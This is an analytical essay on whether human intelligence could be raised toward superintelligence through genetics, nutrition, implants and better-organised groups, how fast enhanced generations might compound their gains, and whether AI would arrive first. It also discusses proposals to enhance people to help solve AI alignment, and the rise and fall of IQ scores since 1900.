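The test gives mixed results for the genetic methods. Removing rare, slightly harmful mutations passes easily, because new ones appear in every generation and natural selection clears them out slowly. Common variants that raise intelligence are harder to judge. Their failure to spread to everyone could mean that they have hidden drawbacks, but it isn't good evidence of this, because most have effects so small that selection would barely have acted on them individually. Any drawbacks of very high intelligence itself would appear only when a laboratory changed hundreds of variants together.

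### Are humans the least intelligent species that could have done it?

Bostrom's remark about the stupidest possible species is also his broader reply to the evolutionary objection. If evolution made us only just intelligent enough for civilisation, there is no reason to think our abilities are optimal.

The slowness of evolution gives this some support. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1% would take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, or most of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it helps only people with two copies, but their figure is correct only if a single copy helps. A recessive mutation would take about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would inherit two copies. Either way, many useful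 mutations may still be rare.

Slowness is a weaker explanation for a trait that depends on thousands of genetic variants already in the population, because selection can shift all of them at once. Suppose that in each generation the people who became parents were on average only 0.001 standard deviations more intelligent than their contemporaries, and that children inherited half of this advantage. Over 8,000 generations, or 200,000 years, average intelligence would rise by four standard deviations, provided that new mutations kept replacing the variation that selection used up. Nobody knows how much intelligence actually changed over that period. But if greater intelligence had been useful and had no drawbacks throughout, there was plenty of time for a large increase. So if we are far below the biological maximum, some drawbacks probably held us back. These may no longer matter, as with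 a higher risk of starvation, or they may still apply today.

Bostrom's remark is therefore a reasonable conjecture rather than evidence. We know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation, and one case can't tell us how far its intelligence exceeds the minimum needed to build one. A species well above that minimum would also have found itself to be the first. People like von Neumann, who had ordinary neurons in an ordinary skull, are better evidence of room for improvement. They show that the physical limits are above the human average, but not how far above von Neumann they are.

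### Nutrition, drugs and implants

Better nutrition can raise intelligence without changing genes. Iodine is the best-known example. The body needs it to make the thyroid hormones that guide brain development. A commenter in the forum discussion *SRG 4* roughly estimates that supplying iodine adds 3 or 4 IQ points on average. Iodine easily passes the evolutionary test because it gives the brain something it already needs, but this also means that a child who gets enough gains nothing from more. Better nutrition may have contributed to the rise in test scores during the twentieth century without moving anyone beyond the normal human range.

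Drugs and supplements for healthy people have less to offer. Raising blood glucose can improve performance on demanding mental tasks, according to Bostrom and Sandberg, but the effect is temporary and limited to a particular task. *SRG 4* reports that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, would not be surprised if creatine, a supplement popular with athletes, gave ordinary people an extra 3 points. Even if he is right and the gain adds to those from other supplements, there is no obvious way to repeat it ten times, as a laboratory might repeat embryo selection.

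Implants could in principle go further, because electronic components don't share the limits of neurons. Besides the risks of infection and bleeding, there is evidence, cited by Bostrom, that implants can impair thinking. Parkinson's patients with electrodes deep in their brains did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, selective attention and verbal memory. Bostrom adds that an implant would have to do the work of nearly the whole brain to help it interpret data faster, and not just receive data faster. Anyone who could build such an implant could build a human-level AI, which wouldn't need to be implanted.

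That argument is strong for information going into the brain but weaker for information coming out. People take in a whole scene at a glance but can describe it only slowly, by speaking or typing. An implant that let them express ideas much faster could help groups think together, even if it made no individual cleverer.

Implants in 2026 still mainly restore abilities that people have lost. In 2014, *SRG 4* listed their uses as relieving Parkinson's disease, helping paralysed patients to communicate and controlling robot arms. By 2023, experimental implants let paralysed people produce about 60 to 80 words a minute by trying to talk. This transformed communication for them, but it was only about half the speed of ordinary conversation, so a healthy person would gain nothing from communicating this way.

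## Whether groups of people could become superintelligent

A group can get round most of the limits on a single brain by adding members. Bostrom's collective route to superintelligence therefore requires people who can share what they know, divide the work and recognise each other's good ideas, but nobody has to build a brain far better than today's.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes two ways to make a group more intelligent. One is to increase the number or ability of its members, and biological enhancement could raise their ability. The other is to organise the members better. His suggestions include forecasting markets, reliable lie detectors, online tools for combining people's judgements, and fewer bureaucratic habits such as status games and hiding information. He thinks better organisation is more likely to help other routes to superintelligence than to produce it by itself.

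Bostrom's example of a clear case of collective superintelligence is an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, with present-day communications and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's ability appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at the same time. Bostrom counts this civilisation as only loosely integrated. With much better communication, its inhabitants might work more like a single mind.

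A commenter in *Superintelligence 5* doubts that so many geniuses would help. Europe produced Newton with fewer than 200 million people in 1700, yet today's far larger population doesn't seem to contain many Newtons. The commenter blames limited attention. Each scientist can read only so many papers and tends to choose those that others already cite, so the number of widely read scientists grows much more slowly than the number of scientists. One reply is that we remember Newton's time and place because he lived there, which makes them a poor sample of small populations. Another is that early scientists made the easier discoveries. The known facts fit all of these explanations. If attention is the main limit, though, MegaEarth would need better ways of finding good work before its extra geniuses made much difference.

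### Does humanity already qualify?

Collective ability can grow greatly while brains stay much the same, as a comparison of modern science with a Stone Age band shows. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. Bostrom accepts that present humanity is close to superintelligent by a Pleistocene standard. The band would still be better at tracking an antelope, but a superintelligence only has to be superior across many very general domains. Bostrom thinks that language, and perhaps writing and printing, each increased collective ability so much that one more invention of comparable effect would produce a collective superintelligence.

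Humanity is not a collective superintelligence by his standard, which requires vastly outperforming every current cognitive system. Humanity is one of those systems, and nothing can vastly outperform itself. If the comparison were with a single person, humanity would have qualified long ago.

The definition therefore sets a much higher bar for groups than for individuals. An enhanced person could count as weakly superintelligent by outperforming the best human minds, yet be far less capable than the scientific community, which doesn't count as superintelligent. So the two versions of premise 3, that enhanced people would be superintelligent individually or as a society, are claims about very different levels of ability. Whether enhanced people would count as superintelligent doesn't settle what they could do, so that question needs to be asked directly.

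A large firm is a harder case than humanity as a whole because it acts more like a single agent. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, which no individual could do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, someone steals chewing gum from a shop. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but the company made its decisions about where to put staff and what to tell them months or years earlier. When Bostrom excluded companies from his definition in 1998, he noted that they do much worse than one human brain in many fields. A firm is a strong collective intelligence, but it falls well short of his 2014 threshold.

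A prediction market falls short of superintelligence for a different reason, which is that it is narrow in the way a chess program is. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. This estimate can be better than most of the traders' own, but a market produces estimates only for the questions someone has set up.

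Its accuracy also has a limit, which simple averaging illustrates. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If ρ is 0.2, ten forecasters reduce the variance to 28% of its original value, but a million reduce it only to 20%, the same as five independent forecasters would. Adding people reduces only the errors they don't share. A real market gives more weight to traders who stake more money, so it may do better than a simple average, but traders who have all read the same misleading report will still make the same mistake.

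### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Groups do best when people can split a problem into parts, work on the parts at the same time and check each one separately. Bostrom gives the examples of building a space shuttle and running a chain of hamburger restaurants. The benefit of extra people depends on how much of the work divides. If a fraction *s* has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, *n* people finish faster than one person by a factor of

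1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

When *s* is 10%, ten people are 5.3 times as fast as one and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast. No group, however large, can be more than ten times as fast. Real groups do worse, because members also have to talk to each other, and the number of pairs grows from 45 in a group of ten to 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

Some work may be impossible to divide among many people. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He has the same doubt about problems whose parts all depend on one another, so that nobody can check a step until the whole solution exists. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably fail where Einstein succeeded.

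That judgement depends on an average physicist's chances of finding the theory. If each of 10,000 physicists had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability that at least one would find it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each had a one in a billion chance, the probability would be about 0.001%. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. The group would also have to recognise the right theory among thousands of wrong ones. Einstein didn't work alone either, since he relied on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed decades earlier and that a friend, Marcel Grossmann, helped him to use.

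A group that can't solve a problem directly may still solve it by first creating an intellect that can. Bostrom argues that for this reason speed, collective and quality superintelligence could all eventually reach the same results. This is a reason to expect a highly capable society to build something more intelligent than itself, but until it does, it still can't solve the problems that require that greater intelligence.

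### Do groups have a general intelligence?

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a general factor in groups comparable to *g* in individuals.

In their first study, they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three and tested each person's intelligence. Each group spent up to five hours on shared tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing, and then played draughts against a computer. Scores on the five main tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, and one common factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variance. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its performance at draughts, while its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18.

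The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and found a first factor that explained 44% of the variance. Its final task was an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did this task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, the correlation between members' average intelligence and the group's performance was again 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

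Combining the two studies, Woolley and colleagues compared possible causes of *c*:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Unequal turns at speaking | −0.41 |

In the social-sensitivity test, people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Women scored higher on it, which largely explained the link between *c* and the share of women in a group. The speaking result came from a subset of groups whose members wore recording badges. A follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that the eyes test predicted *c* equally well in groups that met online.

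These results show that some groups did better than others on several tasks, but the headline figure makes the factor look stronger than it is. With five tests and an average correlation of 0.28, the first factor will explain about (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%, of the variance, and even with five unrelated tests it would explain at least 20%. A method that counts only shared variance gave 31% in the first study and 35% in the second. In the first study, *c* was closely tied to the puzzles (0.86) and the typing (0.80), but much less to brainstorming (0.38).

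The evidence that members' intelligence hardly matters is weaker still. With 40 groups, an observed correlation of 0.19 between average intelligence and *c* is compatible with a true value from about −0.13 to 0.47. Random assignment also makes the groups' average intelligence more alike. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7, so the study couldn't compare very able groups with ordinary ones.

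Later research hasn't settled the matter. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight samples totalling 857 groups and found that *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, half the value in the draughts study. Most of the studies hadn't controlled for members' intelligence. In the five samples that had, average IQ barely correlated with performance (0.06). But *High-performing teams* reports a correlation of 0.31 between members' intelligence and group performance from earlier meta-analyses, which would make members' intelligence at least as important as *c*. Its own study found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, the eyes test or the share of women, though groups with more conscientious members did better.

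Bates and Gupta went further in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences in group performance. Riedl, Kim and colleagues analysed 22 studies with 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021). They found good support for a general factor and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than its members' individual skill does. They had more groups than Rowe and colleagues, but their team included Woolley and Thomas Malone, who both worked on the 2010 study, so theirs isn't an independent check. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because a group solving a puzzle can adopt its most able member's answer, while a group typing a text together depends on everyone.

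Even a small correlation between a group's average IQ and its performance could matter if enhancement were large. For random groups of three, raising every member's IQ by 10 points raises the group's average by 1.15 of its standard deviations. Group performance would then improve by 0.07 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.06, and by 0.36 if it is 0.31. A 40-point rise would improve performance by 0.28 and 1.4 standard deviations, if the relationship stayed linear that far outside the data. These correlations come from tasks that take a few hours, and may be a poor guide to problems that take a talented person ten years.

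Just as IQ ranks people against other people, *c* ranks groups against other groups, so it also does not show that groups are cleverer than individuals. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats synergy, which concerns whether a team can outperform its best member, as a separate line of research.

### The collective brain

Small teams solving puzzles are a poor model of a civilisation, because most of its members never meet. Muthukrishna and Henrich's *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016) explains a civilisation's abilities through cultural learning. People copy skills from others, usually imperfectly, and some of the copies are improvements. Most inventions come from luck, small refinements and new combinations of existing ideas. A society therefore innovates faster if it has more people in contact with one another, and if they copy accurately but differ enough to try different things.

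Henrich had set out the effect of population size in a 2004 model. In each generation, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person. They fall short by α on a typical attempt, and β measures how much their results vary. The best of them sets the standard for the next generation. The change in average skill per generation is

−α + β × (0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill improves only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the population must exceed about 615, and below that number people gradually lose the skill. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people later used a simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Henrich used the model to explain this difference. Archaeologists dispute his explanation, partly because people may give up a tool when they no longer need it.

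In the model, enhancement could help a whole society by making people better learners. If this reduced α from 7β to 5β, the minimum population would fall from 615 to 83. It would also add 2β to the change in skill in every generation, about as much as making the population seven times larger. But Muthukrishna and Henrich also argue that the collective brain makes its members cleverer by giving them concepts and habits of thought that earlier people lacked. Some of what we measure as individual ability may therefore be a product of the society.

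### Chollet's argument

The AI researcher François Chollet draws a stronger conclusion in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that a brain is only one part of an intelligent system, along with a body, an environment and a culture. A child who grew up without human company would not become an intelligent adult in the ordinary sense, and most people with exceptionally high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He says that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and that civilisation as a whole gradually improves itself. He is arguing against the idea that a machine could rapidly redesign itself, but the argument applies equally to an enhanced geneticist who is supposed to produce a more intelligent successor.

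Bostrom's book already contained a reply to part of this. Humans have intensively trained chimpanzees and dolphins, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of these animals has science. Many human mental abilities are also highly developed in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. Human achievement may require culture, but culture produces it only in certain kinds of brain. This shows that differences between species matter a great deal, but not how much a further improvement in human brains would add.

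Chollet's point about individuals is also a weaker objection than it looks. No individual has designed and built an airliner from raw materials either, but civilisation builds them routinely. If civilisation is more capable than any of its members, it might well produce a mind more capable than any of them.

His account even helps the collective version of Bostrom's argument, which does not require one person to do everything. How much abler people would add depends mainly on what holds civilisation back. They would speed up the whole system if scientists are short of good ideas, but would add much less if scientists are mainly waiting for experiments, money or each other's attention.

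### What a higher average does

Even a moderate rise in average ability has a large effect on the number of very able people. With the mean at 100, a score of 145 is three standard deviations above it, and about 0.135% of people exceed it. If the mean rises to 110 on the old scale, 145 is only 2.33 standard deviations above it, and about 0.98% exceed it. That is about seven times as many. In a country with 50 million adults, the number would go from about 67,000 to 490,000. The effect is greater at higher scores:

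| IQ on the old scale | Share above it, mean 100 | Share above it, mean 110 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 11 | 4 times |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 102 | 7 times |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 14 times |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 136,000 | 26 times |

The same arithmetic works in reverse, and a 10-point fall would make people above 145 about eleven times rarer.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve even far from the mean, that the standard deviation stays at 15, and that everyone gains the 10 points. If the standard deviation fell to 14, the share of people scoring 145 or higher would grow 4.6-fold instead of sevenfold. If only one person in ten gained the 10 points, it would grow 1.6-fold. The calculation also assumes that a score of 145 reached through enhancement reflects the same ability as one reached without it.

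Bostrom's forecasts rely on this effect. He considers a case where more than 90% of parents choose the best of 100 embryos, for a gain of about 19 points. He expects IQs typical of eminent scientists to become more than ten times as common in the first generation and thousands of times as common in the second. If the typical score is 160 and the gain doubles in the second generation, shifting the whole bell curve by the full gain makes such people about 100 times as common in the first generation and about 2,250 times as common in the second.

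On an exact bell curve, raising the mean by about 40 points would be enough to match MegaEarth. Someone who is one in 10 billion is 6.36 standard deviations above the mean, and making such people a million times as common, or 1 in 10,000, requires raising the mean by 2.64 standard deviations. Earth's eight billion people would then include about 800,000 of them, slightly more than MegaEarth's 700,000. In the earlier example of iterated embryo selection, the line passed 40 points between the fifth and tenth rounds with Herasight's score, and by the fifth with a perfect one. The collective version of premise 3 may therefore need much less enhancement than the 100 points that premise 2 requires.

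Even if only 0.25% of people had the 40-point gain, there would be about 2,000 people at this level, compared with roughly one today. The smaller planet would be less capable than MegaEarth, which would also have a million times as many ordinary researchers and engineers, but it would have far fewer people to coordinate.

The weakest assumption is that a Newton is just a person with a very high IQ. Great scientific work probably also depends on persistence, good judgment about which problems to work on, and being in the right place at the right time. Suppose scientific genius is a trait that correlates with IQ at only 0.5, and enhancement leaves those other factors unchanged. A 40-point rise in average IQ would then raise the trait by 1.32 standard deviations rather than 2.64. People of Newton's rank would become about 2,300 times as common rather than a million times, and Earth would have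 about 1,900 of them.

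## How fast each generation could improve on the last

A country with more people of exceptional ability would have more exceptional geneticists, and some of them would work on enhancement. This is part of the basis for premise 4 of Bostrom's argument, that enhanced people would speed up further biological enhancement as well as machine intelligence. If each generation found a better way to enhance the next, the gains could compound, much as in Good's intelligence explosion.

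### A loop with a 25-year delay

Each round of improvement would take about 25 years. A clinic selects or edits an embryo using the best method it has, and the child grows up, trains as a scientist and starts independent research at about 25. She and her contemporaries then find a better method, which clinics use for the next generation. Four rounds would take a century. Very gifted people may start sooner, as von Neumann did, but even if they started at 20, four rounds would take 80 years.

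Even if every parent used the technology, the research workforce would change slowly. Suppose clinics enhance every child conceived from 2027 onwards, scientists work for 40 years, and the number of scientists stays the same. Enhanced scientists would begin entering the profession in about 2052, and would make up half of it by about 2072 and all of it by 2092.

Iterated embryo selection could put each group of children much further ahead of the last, but it doesn't remove this delay, because the children still have to grow up before they can improve the method. Ordinary scientists would keep working in the meantime and would make any progress that came before 2052. The loop adds only what enhanced people contribute beyond the work of ordinary scientists.

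Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on two quantities. Let *m* be the factor by which useful research increases from one generation to the next, and *d* the factor by which the difficulty of gaining another IQ point increases. If the first enhanced generation gains 10 points, the second gains another 10 × *m*/*d*, the third 10 × (*m*/*d*)², and so on. If *m*/*d* is 0.5, the total never passes 20 points. If *m*/*d* is 1.3, the gains are 10, 13, 17, 22 and 29 points, a total of about 90 after five generations, or 125 years. These numbers are invented, but they show that each generation could improve on the last and the total gain could still be small.

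*m* would rise if many people used the technology, or if enhanced people tended to choose genetics over law or finance. *d* would rise as selection used up genetic variation and larger changes brought more side effects. It would also rise if researchers had to wait for one group of children to grow up before they could safely go further with the next.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best evidence on *d* comes from other fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and measure the two separately for various industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, research effort was rising and productivity was falling. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Warsh, in *The great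 productivity stagnation*, quotes their estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years.

At that rate, research productivity falls by a factor of about 3.8 in 25 years. With the same number of scientists, each generation would have to be nearly four times as productive as the last to maintain the same growth rate. At the rate for computer chips, it would have to be nearly six times as productive.

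Whether a 10-point rise in average IQ could produce a fourfold increase depends on who makes the discoveries. The rise would make people above 145 about seven times as common. That could be enough to outpace the growing difficulty if a field depends on such people, but probably not if it depends mostly on the average researcher or on experiments that can't be sped up.

The comparison with other fields is also imperfect. Bloom and colleagues measured the effort needed to sustain growth at a constant percentage rate, and each doubling of chip density adds more than all the earlier doublings combined. Adding a fixed 10 points each generation may be easier. *Draft for comment*, an essay about how people have interpreted the study, agrees that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. Chips kept improving for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers.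 An enhancement programme could do the same, but then much of its progress would come from having more researchers rather than more intelligent ones.

### Pearce's faster loop

David Pearce makes the strongest claim for a loop of biological self-improvement, but he doesn't think it can happen through successive generations of children. He expects parents to choose genes for intelligence and the results to accumulate, but over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he calls a momentous change but "not a BioSingularity". The intelligence explosion he describes depends on adults who edit their own genomes and then use their improved minds to make the next edit.

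This would remove the 25-year wait. If an adult could make an edit, benefit from it and design the next one within two years, a dozen rounds of editing would fit into the time it takes to raise one scientist. He thinks that with AI tools, only a few participants would need to understand the genetic code itself. He also imagines people growing new neurons and enlarging their skulls to make room for them.

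He admits that all of this would be hard to test. Randomised trials that followed people through their long lives would take decades, and he doubts that ethics committees would approve most of them. He adds that trials may be nearly impossible because everyone except an identical twin is genetically unique. This overstates the problem, since drug trials also use genetically different people and average over the differences. He proposes that "biohackers" try out their edits in computer models and then experiment on themselves without official permission.

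But the loop works only if people can tell which edits helped. A trial that compares two groups needs about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 3 IQ points. A lone biohacker who took a test before and after an edit would learn very little, because one person's results a month apart differ by about 8 points even without an edit. Larger gains would be easier to see, but no single edit is known to produce one in a healthy adult.

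Pearce's example shows how side effects accumulate. Biologists improved the memory of mice by giving them extra copies of the gene for a receptor called NR2B, but the mice also seem to feel more pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same edit might add a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. That second edit could have its own effects, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of edits. A computer model could help only if it had been trained on data from people with similar combinations of edits, and no such people exist.

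Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on AI safety and now promotes genetic enhancement, doubts that methods for enhancing adults could be developed quickly. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he points out that geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying living people, whereas testing a new brain treatment on one volunteer might take a year to produce one data point. The volunteer might also need months or years to develop the new ways of thinking it allows. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it improves a human mind. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility that lets a growing brain adjust to a genetic change. He thinks only an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would give adult enhancement much chance of arriving first.

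Benson-Tilsen has an interest in the comparison, since he works on embryos, but his reasons are good. A biological explosion would therefore face delays with either method. Embryo methods can draw on plenty of genetic data but need a generation to show results, while adult methods might show results sooner but would require researchers to gather nearly all the evidence from scratch.

### Would machines arrive first?

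In 2014, Bostrom thought machines would probably reach superintelligence before biology did. He cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, though he thought it could come much sooner or much later. On the survey's forecast, an enhanced child conceived in 2014 would turn 25 in about 2040 and have a decade to work before machines had an even chance of reaching human-level intelligence.

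A child conceived in 2027 will be 25 in about 2052. Forecasts of when machines will reach general intelligence vary widely, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032, when this child would be about five. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that a system powerful enough to take over the world will arrive within 15 years. He argues that today's systems owe most of their abilities to human examples and still need far more data than people do to learn something new.

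Even under a forecast that allows for long delays, the child would probably not turn 25 before such a system arrived. One of Benson-Tilsen's illustrations is a 5% chance of arrival each year. At that rate, she would have about a 28% chance of turning 25 first. At 10% a year, her chance would be about 7%.

A couple using embryo selection in 2027 might add only 2 or 3 points to their daughter's IQ. Large gains require repeated selection or extensive editing, and neither is ready. If the first children from repeated selection were conceived in 2040, which is optimistic, they would be 25 in about 2065. On forecasts like these, human-level AI is more likely to arrive before the first greatly enhanced generation grows up than after. Bostrom's view that AI would come first looks safer now than it did in 2014. The main exception would be if people deliberately slowed AI down.

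### Enhancing people to make AI safe

Some people want to slow AI down partly to give enhancement time to work. They worry about existential risk, the risk that something will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. They think advanced AI will do this unless researchers first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people want. According to Benson-Tilsen, who argues for enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sees amplifying human intelligence as a main way out, or the main one, if people can delay AI for a while. Yudkowsky hopes that much more intelligent people would solve alignment.

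Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if general AI arrived within 15 years, and he regards stopping AI progress as the top priority. But he argues that a pause only postpones the danger unless people make progress on a lasting solution in the meantime. If that solution turns out to be enhanced people, having them a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

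He supports this with a calculation. Suppose there is a constant probability *h* each year that dangerous AI arrives, if it hasn't already. The chance of reaching year *t* without it is (1 − *h*)*ᵗ*. If enhanced people would end the danger in year 50, and more funding would let them do it in year 40, the funding reduces the risk by

(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰.

With *h* at 5%, half the probability falls within 14 years, and the reduction is still about 5 percentage points. With *h* at 10%, the reduction is about 1 point.

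The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the small chance that AI takes a very long time. With *h* at 20%, the reduction is only about 0.01 points. The formula also assumes that AI arriving before the deadline would certainly be fatal and that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If AI would be fatal one time in five, and enhanced people had a one in ten chance of preventing it, the 5 points would shrink to 0.1. That reduction might still justify some funding, because so few people work on enhancement, but it is a much weaker claim.

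*HIA and X-risk part 1* also argues that alignment needs intelligence more than most problems do. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if the first powerful AI kills everyone, nobody can try again, so people have to get the theory right beforehand. Benson-Tilsen adds that people would have less reason to gamble on AI if millions of gifted people were already curing diseases. He doesn't expect a large effect, since many AI developers also want money, power or status.

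His shortest argument is a version of the reversal test, which asks people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would favour the opposite change. He thinks making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk from AI, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so making people more intelligent probably would lower the risk. A critic has no reason to grant the first premise, because less intelligent people might take much longer to build dangerous AI, or never manage it.

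### Faster safety or faster AI?

Benson-Tilsen himself gives the critics' best reasons in a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He distinguishes large, expensive training runs from theoretical research that a few people can do on ordinary computers. Enhancement would especially speed up the theoretical research, because intelligence helps most where progress depends on difficult ideas, and this research is also the hardest to regulate. Regulation depends more on explaining, persuading and negotiating, and most of the officials responsible for it would have been born too early to benefit from enhancement. AI companies could also offer the most able young people more money and status than safety research can.

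Suppose building dangerous AI needs 30 more years of research and solving alignment needs 40. If enhanced people double the pace of both, the times become 15 and 20 years, and the dangerous AI still arrives first. Enhancement changes the order only if it speeds up alignment research more than AI development, or if a ban holds AI development back. More competent people might also manage the transition better, as Bostrom hopes, but their competence doesn't determine whether they work on alignment or on building dangerous AI.

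In a discussion of Benson-Tilsen's March 2026 proposal, *New cause area*, one commenter argues that enhancement is too indirect and that it would be better to work on alignment now. The commenter says an aligned AI could then help develop enhancement far more quickly and safely than people could alone. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement should come first because alignment is too hard for people as they are. They therefore disagree mostly about how hard alignment is and how long AI will take, and advances in genetics wouldn't settle either question.

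The same commenter worries about "unaligned" people, since higher intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness and a very able person with bad aims could do exceptional harm. The commenter would fund moral enhancement alongside cognitive enhancement, and suggests offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who accept both. The commenter admits that it is unclear who would define moral improvement, and nobody has a genetic score for wisdom that could make such an offer meaningful.

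Another participant points out that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, may be able to raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. If so, it is a much better way to help most children. Benson-Tilsen agrees that it should be a high priority, but replies that lead can be removed only once, and that he specifically wants more people of very high ability.

Others object on grounds of justice. One commenter says that returning to the subject at all drives potential allies away and harms groups who suffered under eugenics, the movement that led governments to sterilise people by force in the early twentieth century. Benson-Tilsen opposes coercion and wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone. A critic answers that the technology's inventors won't control how it is used. The critic expects that if Bulgarians adopted enhancement and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would come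 to treat Romanians as inferiors.

Benson-Tilsen is not very worried about this, because enhanced children would differ among themselves and overlap with everyone else. The overlap depends on the size of the gain. If both groups have a standard deviation of 15 points and the average gain is 5, a randomly chosen unenhanced person would outscore a randomly chosen enhanced one about 41% of the time, and nobody could tell the groups apart in daily life. But he hopes for gains of 30 to 50 points, and at 40 points the unenhanced person would score higher only about 3% of the time.

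## The rise and fall of IQ scores since 1900

If old test results can be taken at face value, people today score nearly 30 IQ points higher than people did a century ago. This rise happened without embryo selection or gene editing. Psychologists call it the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who drew attention to it in the 1980s. Scores have since fallen in several countries, which researchers call the reverse Flynn effect.

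### Linking old tests to new ones

Publishers reset the average score to 100 with each new edition of an IQ test, so researchers have to compare editions to measure change, most directly by giving both to the same people. Suppose a group averages 100 on a new test and 106 on one whose norms are 20 years older. The older reference sample performed worse, so the population average has risen 6 points in 20 years, or 3 a decade. Half the group should take the old test first and half the new one, because people usually do better on their second test. Researchers can then add up the gains from successive pairs of editions.

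Each link can introduce an error. Chance adds little, since the average of 2,000 randomly chosen people is usually within 0.7 points of the population's. Recruitment can add more. If a publisher recruits people who average 2 points above the population, the gain up to that edition will look 2 points too large and the next gain 2 points too small. An error of that size is two-thirds of the rise expected over ten years. Armies that test nearly every young man avoid this problem, and Norway's has used the same test since 1954. But its results cover only men of one age, and some questions may have become harder or easier as language and schools changed.

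In 1984, Flynn showed that each American reference sample between 1932 and 1978 had performed better on IQ tests than the one before. The gains added up to 13.8 points in 46 years, or 3 points a decade. Three years later, he reported gains of 5 to 25 points in a single generation in 14 countries. Psychologists had noticed rising scores long before Flynn, but mostly blamed faulty samples or statistical artefacts, according to *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015).

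Pietschnig and Voracek combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people who took tests between 1909 and 2013. They found gains on every kind of test, but of different sizes:

| Kind of test | What it measures | Points per decade | Points per decade in the latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Reasoning that needs little prior knowledge, such as continuing a series of numbers | 4.1 | 2.2 (1985–2013) |
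| Spatial | Rotating objects in the mind | 3.0 | – |
| Full-scale | A mixture of abilities | 2.8 | 2.3 (from the mid-1970s) |
| Crystallised | Knowledge, such as the meanings of words | 2.1 | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

A gain of 2.8 full-scale IQ points a decade comes to about 29 points over the whole period, but the rate varied widely. Scores rose by 7.2 points a decade between the 1920s and 1935, by 2.1 between 1935 and 1947, and by 3.0 between 1947 and 1976. The researchers suggest that poor food and stress held scores back during the Second World War, though they didn't test this. The figures for the first decades are less certain because the earliest evidence comes from a revision of one American test.

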